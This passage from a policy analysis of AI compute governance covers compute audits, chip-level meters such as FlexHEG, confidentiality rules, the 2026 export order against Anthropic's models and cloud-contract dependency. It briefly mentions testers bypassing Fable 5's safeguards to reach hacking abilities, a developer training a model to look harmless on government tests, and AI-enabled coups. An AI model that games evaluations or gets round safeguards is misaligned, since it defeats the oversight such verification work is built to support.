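Finally, an independent auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. An executive who risks personal trouble for a false figure is likely to have staff check it first. That wouldn't help if executives lied or employees hid work from them, risks that Dean and Larsen acknowledge.

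Larsen and Dean do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a binding limit would have strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure (this figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 6%). The estimate is a forecast, since no company has yet built such a system. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

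A 6% error would be too small to hide the slowdown in the paper's example, where capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, counting the customer requests that feed into training. But if the 6% refers to a company's total compute, then for OpenAI at the end of 2025 it would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Colossus 1 had when it first set the record. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. An audit with this error could show how a company divides its compute, but it couldn't rule out that the company had trained one more large model.

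Companies would be under more pressure to misreport these figures if a regulator or court used them to decide whether a company had become too powerful than if the figures were published only for information.

### Having the hardware keep the record

An auditor who works from a company's logs still depends on the company to have logged everything. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips themselves should keep part of the record, and later proposals build on this idea. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it, software built into the chip would save a snapshot of the model's weights from time to time during training. It would compute a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if anything in the snapshot changes, and store the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the training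 run, which they would compare with the records from a sample of chips.

Shavit drew on an earlier technique called proof-of-learning, in which the checker repeats short stretches of the training. If the declared code and data turn one snapshot of the model into the next, the developer's account of the training is probably true. This requires access to the developer's model and data, so Shavit suggested running the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the model would need far too much computing at this scale.

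*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how such checks could fit into "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The operator then shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Take a cluster of 30,000 H100s over 30 days, which has 21.6 million chip-hours. If the verifier has confirmed 20.6 million of them, one million are left:

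10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Even at twice that speed, with 8-bit numbers, the unexplained hours would be too few for a training run of 10^25 operations, so the verifier would not need to know what the chips did in them. If a company has many clusters, though, the verifier would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in training across several sites may require monitoring even fairly small data centres.

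Three kinds of hardware could supply the records.

**Counters on the chip.** Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, its memory use, its power draw and the data it exchanges with other chips. In principle, they could measure the compute that developers now have to estimate from parameters or utilisation. But Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to withstand tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari considers repurposed counters the cheapest way to meter compute and the weakest against a determined opponent. They would suit a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

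**Signed workload certificates.** Some chips can run code in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't look into, then sign a statement about what ran there. A developer could use this to show a regulator that a training run stayed below a compute limit, that it did not use a prohibited dataset, or that a safety test produced a given result. The regulator would not see the model or the data but, as with location checks, would have to trust the chipmaker. That may be acceptable to an American regulator and an American chip company, but it would be much harder for China to accept.

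The H100 has the basic functions needed to verify what it is used for. But Ansari reports that current versions don't support jobs spread over several chips, and a frontier training run needs thousands. Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will remove this limit.

**Separate guarantee processors.** The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) proposal would put a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. It could record how much compute a job used without double counting, identify the training data by its hashes, and support a claim that the chip had not done something. If anyone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets.

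Governments that trust neither each other nor each other's suppliers have to be able to trust FlexHEG, so its designers recommend publishing the guarantee processor's design for anyone to inspect. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and think that strong physical protection could take several years. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips.

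### Six layers of evidence

None of these devices would have to work alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks, confirming that AI chips are used as declared and confirming that they have no undeclared uses. The second task includes accounting for all the work at known data centres and checking that nobody has hidden other data centres. Drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts, they find six largely independent ways for states to carry out this verification.

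One of the six methods uses security features built into the chips, such as those used to produce signed certificates. Two use separate devices: taps on the connections between chips, which include some forms of FlexHEG, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The verifier would use the sensor readings to estimate how much work the chips had done, then check whether the declared jobs added up to that amount. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

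Baker and colleagues see a trade-off between these layers. Features built into the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but existing chips may have to be replaced first. External devices could often be fitted to chips already in use. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start almost immediately, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company.

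Baker and colleagues believe each layer could in time verify compliance by itself, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They are writing about governments determined to hide their activities, a much harder case than a company subject to its own regulator. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often substitute for advanced technology. A regulator that can enter a data centre, question its engineers and fine the company for a false answer may not need a tamper-proof processor on every chip.

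### How ready the technology is

Ansari rated twenty hardware-related mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. The ratings below cover the mechanisms most relevant to chip use.

| Mechanism | What it would record | Whom it could convince | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, power draw | A regulator with a cooperative provider | Currently deployable |
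| Workload classification | Whether chips appear to be training AI | A regulator with a cooperative provider | Currently deployable with cooperation; otherwise near-term |
| Physical inspection | Equipment and records on site | Anyone whom the operator admits | Currently deployable |
| Counting operations on the chip | Total operations | A national regulator | Requires R&D |
| Signed workload certificates | Specific claims about a job | A regulator that trusts the chipmaker | Requires R&D |
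| Snapshots and repeated training | Whether a declared training run took place | Inspectors with access to a trusted cluster | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Compute, data and other properties of a job | Rival governments | Requires R&D |

"Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, so they would not reflect unpublished work at a chip company. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Some of the evidence was already a year or two old.

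Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full meter, and that the meter would take another four years to become widespread enough. Had the work begun when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034. AI may now speed up the design work, but companies would still have to manufacture the new chips and wait for them to replace the old ones. A common hardware standard is practical because few companies manufacture advanced chips, but their number may grow in the meantime.

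Workload classification is further along, but its results are less useful for this purpose than they sound. In one set of tests, classifiers used signals such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against operators who disguise their work. And in a frontier developer's data centre, nearly all the work is AI, so learning that the chips are running AI adds little.

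Ansari argues that this hardware should be judged by whether it reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, since no device can resist every attack. An assessor could accept that standard too, because if a company's meters stopped working or showed signs of interference, the assessor would at least know where to ask questions.

### What a perfect meter could not show

If every chip had a tamper-proof meter, the readings might show that a company performed 3 × 10^24 operations last week by running its newest model on its own premises. The engineers could have been repairing the billing system with the model, testing whether it would help someone build a weapon, or having it write training material for its successor. The chips, the model and much of the code would be the same in all three cases.

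A signed certificate or a guarantee processor could narrow down what chips were used for by showing which code and data they ran. Someone would still have to decide what the work was for, and the answer can change after the chips have finished. For example, a test that reveals where a model behaves dangerously may also show its developers what to improve in the next one, and a conversation generated for a customer can later be used as training data.

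Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define the term so that limits on these activities would slow AI progress even if companies adapted to the definition, for example by relabeling their work. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how the definition applies. The simplest definition that meets both requirements counts everything an AI company does. They reject it because it would leave no room for safety research and would limit outsiders' access to models, and that access spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

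Their compromise tends to count doubtful cases as capabilities work and treats activities that need little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense if the aim is to slow AI development, but the second could mislead someone assessing power. For example, a company might use a tiny share of its chips to run an unreleased model that finds security flaws in other organisations' software, and so gain considerable power over them.

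The detailed logs would therefore be more useful to an assessor than the published percentages. Dean and Larsen's database would record which model handled each internal request, so an assessor with access could add up the work a company had done with models nobody else could use. The table the company published every two weeks would not include that total.

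## Who would control access to the data, and what could they do with it?

An AI company's internal logs would give an assessor better evidence of its power than any current public record, and the company largely decides who reads them. Cloud providers, chipmakers and government agencies hold other evidence, which most confidentiality rules allow them to share with a national government but not more widely. Regulators can use this evidence to study a company, but journalists and the public see very little of it, and hardly anyone is able to assess the government itself well.

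### Six keepers

| Keeper | What it would hold | Who could demand it | Whom it could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Job logs, training compute, unreleased models | The EU's AI Office; a court or congressional committee with a subpoena | The public, rivals, and any evaluator working by consent |
| Cloud provider | Customers' names, chip-hours and payments | Investigators with a subpoena or court order; export officials | Nearly everyone else |
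| Chipmaker | Sales records, serial numbers, some location data | Export officials | Anyone without legal power over it |
| National agency | Notifications, licence applications, survey answers | Courts and the legislature | The public, where an exemption applies |
| Outside auditor | Unredacted company records | A regulator, if the law provides for it | Anyone else, under its contract |
| International body (none exists yet) | States' declarations and inspection results | Member states, under a treaty | The public |

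No American agency has a general power, like the AI Office's, to demand a developer's training records, but Congress could subpoena them. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A committee's majority normally controls its subpoenas, so the party in power would often decide whether the records were examined.

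The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars cloud providers and other companies that sell computing services to the public from volunteering customer records to the government. Officials can get a customer's name, length of service and means of payment with a subpoena, but need a court order for most other records. The act does not stop a provider from giving the same records to a private researcher, though the provider's contracts usually will.

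Nvidia's customers compete with each other, and Nvidia can see from their orders which of them plan to expand and when. Through its Fleet Intelligence software, it will also have the location of some foreign customers' chips. Nvidia has also invested in developers that buy from it. A developer that worries about this has few other places to buy chips, so an assessor might want to examine the power of Nvidia itself, which would hold this data.

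The usual model for an international body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material. Its standard agreement obliges it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, so it makes limited data public even when states cooperate fully. States can also stop cooperating, as North Korea did when it expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and 2009. An AI agency would likewise depend on the cooperation of the United States and China, where most of the chips are.

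### What the confidentiality clauses protect

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and source code, as well as inspections, legal proceedings, and public and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need to assess risk and exercise their powers, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

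Deleting the data protects companies against leaks and speculative searches, but an assessor who wants to know in 2030 how one developer overtook the others may find that the AI Office no longer has the figures. The confidentiality rules do allow limited disclosure. Trade secret protection has exceptions, including one for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, and the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

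California's SB 53 has separate rules for published and unpublished documents. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and summaries of the risk from internal use of models from disclosure under the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. The Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The risk summaries matter most for tracking who holds power, because they are the only Californian filing that might reveal a strong model before its release.

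New York's act excludes only contact details from the published list of developers. But the state's freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. A compute figure would probably qualify, so even if the new office used its discretion to require developers to report one, the public might never see it.

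The strictest confidentiality clause covers export controls, which now produce the most detailed records of who has advanced chips abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications, required reports and the results of investigations from the public, unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. The clause would presumably cover the monthly reports on American companies' chips in Malaysia and four other countries.

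Agencies often compromise by publishing totals, as the EU does for data centres. In an industry with so few companies, though, a total can reveal one company's holdings to another. Suppose an agency reports that data centres in one region hold a million H100-equivalents, and only two companies operate there. The company with 600,000 can subtract its own share and learn that its rival has 400,000, while the public learns only the total.

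### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

At least one outside organisation, METR, has seen the kind of breakdown that someone assessing power would want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says Anthropic gave it access to information including training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the best material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

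Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could help other developers, is believable. If a rival learned that Anthropic had doubled the share of compute it spent on one kind of reinforcement learning, the rival would know where to look for the next improvement without running the failed experiments itself. This reason would also help explain why Anthropic lets METR see compute data that it will not publish.

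Two versions of one Anthropic risk report show how much redaction can change a reader's impression. The public version, in August, put the speed-up of the company's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but only readers of the private version could tell how close the company was to a factor of 2.

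Some critics think such access is worth little. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on Gyges's point about revocable authority, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

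Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is no check at all. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, and its right to disclose redactions would be a good term in any compute auditor's contract. But an evaluator that depends on the company for its next visit has a reason to use that right cautiously.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that confidential audits also prevent anyone else from learning from the experts' judgement or improving their method. This matters because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

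This objection applies less to total chip-hours than to the split between safety and other research. An auditor can confirm the total by a method everyone knows in advance, but reasonable people will classify the same jobs differently.

Security is another reason for secrecy. Anthropic, describing its work with evaluators, wrote that some of the information relevant to safety "could be useful to malicious actors". Auditors who hold such information become targets too. In August METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and once tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. An organisation holding the compute records of every leading developer would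 attract more determined attackers, including states.

These arguments are strongest for recent and detailed data. They justify hiding the location of a model's weights or last week's allocation of chips to each research project, but they are much weaker reasons to hide a company's total compute from a year ago. By now, rivals have largely guessed that total, and newer methods have made the work done with it outdated.

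### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Governments keep secrets about AI for similar reasons, and the US government has been more secretive than most American companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for developers to let officials examine their best models before release. In early August, the White House announced that the framework was finished but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

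Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, it also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. The government produced 132 pages within two weeks, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that the text was still unpublished in September.

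The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the administration declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The index that came with the refusal lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, and the government withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

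The main document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is seven pages long. The government cited three exemptions for it. Exemption 1 covers classified national security information, Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice.

Officials may have good reason to hide part of this. A developer that knew exactly how the government tests for hacking ability could train its model to look harmless on those tests, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry officials most. The case for hiding which companies take part, or what law the government relies on, seems weaker. Under Lovett's definition, power is arbitrary unless it is constrained by rules that everyone concerned knows. A company that has received the framework may know the rules, but its customers and competitors do not.

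Federal officials may now have better information about unreleased models than anyone else outside the laboratories, but outsiders cannot find out what those officials collect. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists unresolved issues, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. If it does, the EU's AI Office could lose evidence it would otherwise use to check a company's filings.

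### When the government is the party to assess

A government that collects data on private power also has considerable power of its own, as the US government showed in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and the more powerful Mythos 5 to a limited group. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate American from foreign users at that scale, so it switched both models off for everyone (S&P Global, 2026).

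The government gave substantial reasons. Its letter warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a way around its safeguards that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded with "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

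Anthropic disputed this, saying that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given no details in their first call and had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger because the evidence is not public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own risk assessments, which he said came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had first raised the concern with the White House.

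Amazon's role shows how a private company that holds information about a rival can affect what happens to that rival. Amazon is Anthropic's cloud provider and investor, but it also develops competing models. Its spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often seek its advice on security risks, adding, "we don't share the details of these discussions". Amazon may simply have reported a real flaw, as a responsible tester should. But if cloud providers had to report their customers' use of compute to officials, they would have many more private conversations like this, and customers would not necessarily learn what the providers had said.

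Commerce issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to stop semiconductor sales to particular buyers, but never for anything so broad. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was necessary. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

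The restriction's legal basis is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but restricted every foreign national. The essay also questions whether answering a user's question over the internet "releases" a model's technology, since the user never sees the weights. The bureau's long-standing view of cloud computing supports that doubt. These points are harder for a company to test in court because the 2018 act exempts decisions under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies.

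Members of Congress objected within days. An 18 June letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new use of export-control powers, with consequences for the whole industry. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that developers now know their main products can disappear "under criteria the public has never seen", and calls for legislation that would also bind the next administration.

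Commerce reversed itself after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. It first let selected partners use the models, and Lutnick then announced that exporting them no longer required a licence (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then the order had affected a competitor. On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were.

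The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as proof that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes the administration on most things, but Kessler said something similar. When asked why the next laboratory would come forward, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In a separate article on the June executive order, Just Security had expected courts to stop any compulsory permit system without a statutory basis, but courts have nothing to review if a company complies before anyone issues an order.

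Officials can interfere with a developer's business at short notice, and the developer changes its behaviour to avoid that interference. Republican theorists such as Pettit would call this domination even if every decision so far had been wise. The same think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to what the same power would allow, such as giving one political party early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the other.

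### The dispute with the Pentagon

The June order came during another conflict between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept restrictions. In February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. Just Security reports that this dispute led some people to suspect that Commerce was singling Anthropic out in June, though nobody has shown that the two decisions were connected.

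In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

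That argument matters for studying concentrated power because it describes the government's dependence on a company. An army that relies on a model is exposed to the maker's decisions if the maker can alter the model or refuse certain uses. By Lovett's measure, each side had some power over the other. The Pentagon had a considerable advantage because it could look for another supplier and punish the first one. A register of chips would not show the dependence or the punishment.

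The June order did not rely on compute records, since Fable 5 was already on sale, but such records would matter more for models that are not on sale. An agency that knew about every large training run could put pressure on a developer before the public had heard of the model, without anyone outside knowing. An agency with a list of each company's chips and hosts could also press the data centre, the chip supplier or the foreign landlord. An official who wanted to slow one developer down could already learn from Commerce's monthly reports and licence applications where some of that developer's next chips were going.

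### From verification to remote control

Some people worry that hardware built to verify what chips do could also let someone else control them. That depends on the device. A delay-based location check can only report on a chip's location, because it works by measuring how quickly the chip replies. A FlexHEG processor sits between the chip and its instructions, so it could block jobs as well as record them.

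Updates blur this distinction, because a chipmaker can change the software built into its chips, and a later version may do things the first did not. Customers who accept a harmless reporting feature therefore have to trust whoever approves its updates, and any government that can compel that party. This became a practical question for buyers outside the United States in June 2026, when many of them lost access to two leading AI models overnight because of a dispute they had no part in.

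Sastry and colleagues, who made the classic case for governing compute, warned that the tools for doing so could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran them. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, using methods that protect privacy, reviewing the controls regularly, and adding procedural safeguards against abuse.

The first of four common replies is to collect less. A regulator that needs to know only whether a training run stayed below a limit could receive a signed yes or no instead of the logs. This reduces what an operator could misuse, and Article 78's rule of strict necessity also supports collecting less. But someone assessing how much power companies hold would learn very little from a yes or no about one limit. They need totals to compare companies, and a hostile official or a rival would want those totals too.

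Another option is to divide control over updates. Suppose five organisations in different countries each hold a key, and the chips accept an update only if three of them sign it. Two holders could not add an off switch, but any three could, and any three could also block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. Requiring four signatures would make a takeover harder, but two refusals would then be enough to block a fix. The arrangement only helps if the holders are independent, and five American companies under the same export laws might not be.

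With an open design, like the one proposed for FlexHEG, engineers in Beijing or Brussels could check for hidden functions. Buyers would still need a way to confirm that the factory had followed the design. Nvidia's chips are proprietary, so their owners mostly have to take the company's word that they contain no kill switch.

Independent inspectors avoid much of the problem because counting serial numbers in a data hall gives them no way to disable the chips remotely. They can still leak what they see, and the host can refuse them entry, but a refusal is visible and leaves the chips running. Inspections and sensors outside the chips are slower and less precise, but they are safer for an assessor who wants evidence without giving anyone new control. Processors that can block computations make sense only between states that would otherwise have no agreement.

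### Giving the data to more than one reader

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, such as AI company leaders, heads of state or military officials, could use advanced AI to seize power. One danger it describes is exclusive access, where a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has or even knows about. It therefore calls for transparency about what frontier AI systems can do and how their developers use compute, and for several independent groups to have access to the capabilities.

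Who should receive the data depends on who might misuse AI. If the only worry were a reckless company, reporting to the executive branch would be enough. But if the president or a general might misuse AI, a confidential report to the executive could strengthen the person it should help to restrain. A legislature, a court or an auditor would also need to be able to get the information without the executive's permission.

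Different groups need different amounts of detail. The public could see each large developer's total compute after a delay, and who checked the figure. Accredited auditors and legislative committees could also see how the company divides that compute and which unreleased models it uses. Very few people need to know exactly where model weights are stored. This arrangement would meet most of the commercial and security reasons for secrecy while making it harder for one official or executive to be the only person with this information.

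The Center for American Progress proposes similar protections for decisions. Its proposal would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only if the government disclosed the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress could overrule it. Disclosure matters most to an assessor, because courts and legislators cannot review an order they don't know about.

American law already contains one useful example of shared access. The same 2018 act that keeps export filings from the public requires Commerce to give them to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if either its chair or its senior minority member asks, so a president's party cannot block the request by controlling the chamber. The committee may not publish confidential filings unless its full membership decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest.

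## How much would trustworthy compute data say about who holds power?

An assessor with complete and accurate records of all computing power would know how much compute went into each model, who rents each cluster, and where every chip is and what it is doing. They would then know a lot about the imbalance of power between a developer and everyone else. They would know less about dependency (how hard it is to leave) and almost nothing about arbitrariness (the lack of effective rules on how a company uses its power).

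Anthropic is a good test case because it recently had to publish a lot about itself. It filed a registration statement on 26 October 2026, as a US company must before selling shares to the public. The sale closed on 20 November, according to its announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

### Owning, renting and directing chips

Anthropic runs its models mostly on other companies' machines. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers own the data centres and chips. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also owns the Nvidia chips it rents to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). To depend less on its competitors, Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic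 will lease the computing equipment, with $125.2 billion in rent due over five years.

Owning chips gives a company the right to decide who uses them next, but not necessarily the ability to use them well. SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres and rented out the site after failing to make it work for its own model, Grok (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg). An assessor who counted the chips correctly in April and inferred SpaceX's capability from that count would have overestimated it.

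A company that rents chips can use them on the contract's terms until the contract ends, but it keeps the models it trains. A developer that loses its lease after six months still has the weights, though it may have too few chips to offer the model to customers.

Directing chips means deciding which jobs they run. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work across four families of chips at several providers, so it directs many chips it doesn't own. Others can restrict what Anthropic runs without owning or renting the chips, as the Commerce Department did when its June order led Anthropic to switch off two models.

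A supplier's power over a developer comes from their contract and the shortage of alternatives, and depends little on the supplier's own models. A company that only rents out chips would never appear in a register of training runs, even if many developers relied on it.

### Dependency: who could afford to leave?

The table shows how much Anthropic has promised to pay its four largest cloud suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the other contract terms. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares each contract's yearly value with the supplier's revenue.

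| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 4.1% | After a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 1.5% | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2.1% | As above; it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
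| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 63% | On 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |

Losing Anthropic's business would barely affect revenue at Google, Amazon or Microsoft. If Anthropic left, it would still owe them the minimum payments for chips it no longer used. It could also lose financing. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes up under their commercial agreements.

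Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have good reason to want Anthropic to do well, since all three own shares in it and buy its models. In November Google bought about $10 billion more of Anthropic's stock, and the chip company Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic and offers to finance the rent, bought about $1 billion (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into how its business runs.

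Either side can cancel Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is almost as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if chips became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer a new contract at two to three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause also puts SpaceX at risk, because it would lose income if computing power became cheap and plentiful (凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026)).

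SpaceX earns more than half its revenue by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). But in a shortage, SpaceX could probably find another customer within 90 days, while Anthropic would struggle to replace the chips it rents. So whether SpaceX or Anthropic depends more on the other changes with the chip market.

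Complete cloud records would show what share of Anthropic's chips came from each supplier, which is better evidence than dollar totals that mix prices with quantities. Records of idle capacity would show whether Anthropic could get compute elsewhere. Neither would show a contract's notice period, which can change while the chips stay where they are. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that in May Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX "might need it back". By October the companies had moved the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). That gave Anthropic several more months of security, but even a perfect register of chips would not have recorded the change.

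Compute data are much worse at showing who depends on Anthropic. Suppose a usage disclosure shows that Claude processed 10 trillion tokens for customers in one week. That total could come from ten million people using a million tokens each, or from a hundred software companies using 100 billion each. The companies might have a rival's model ready as a backup, while some of the people might have no good substitute.

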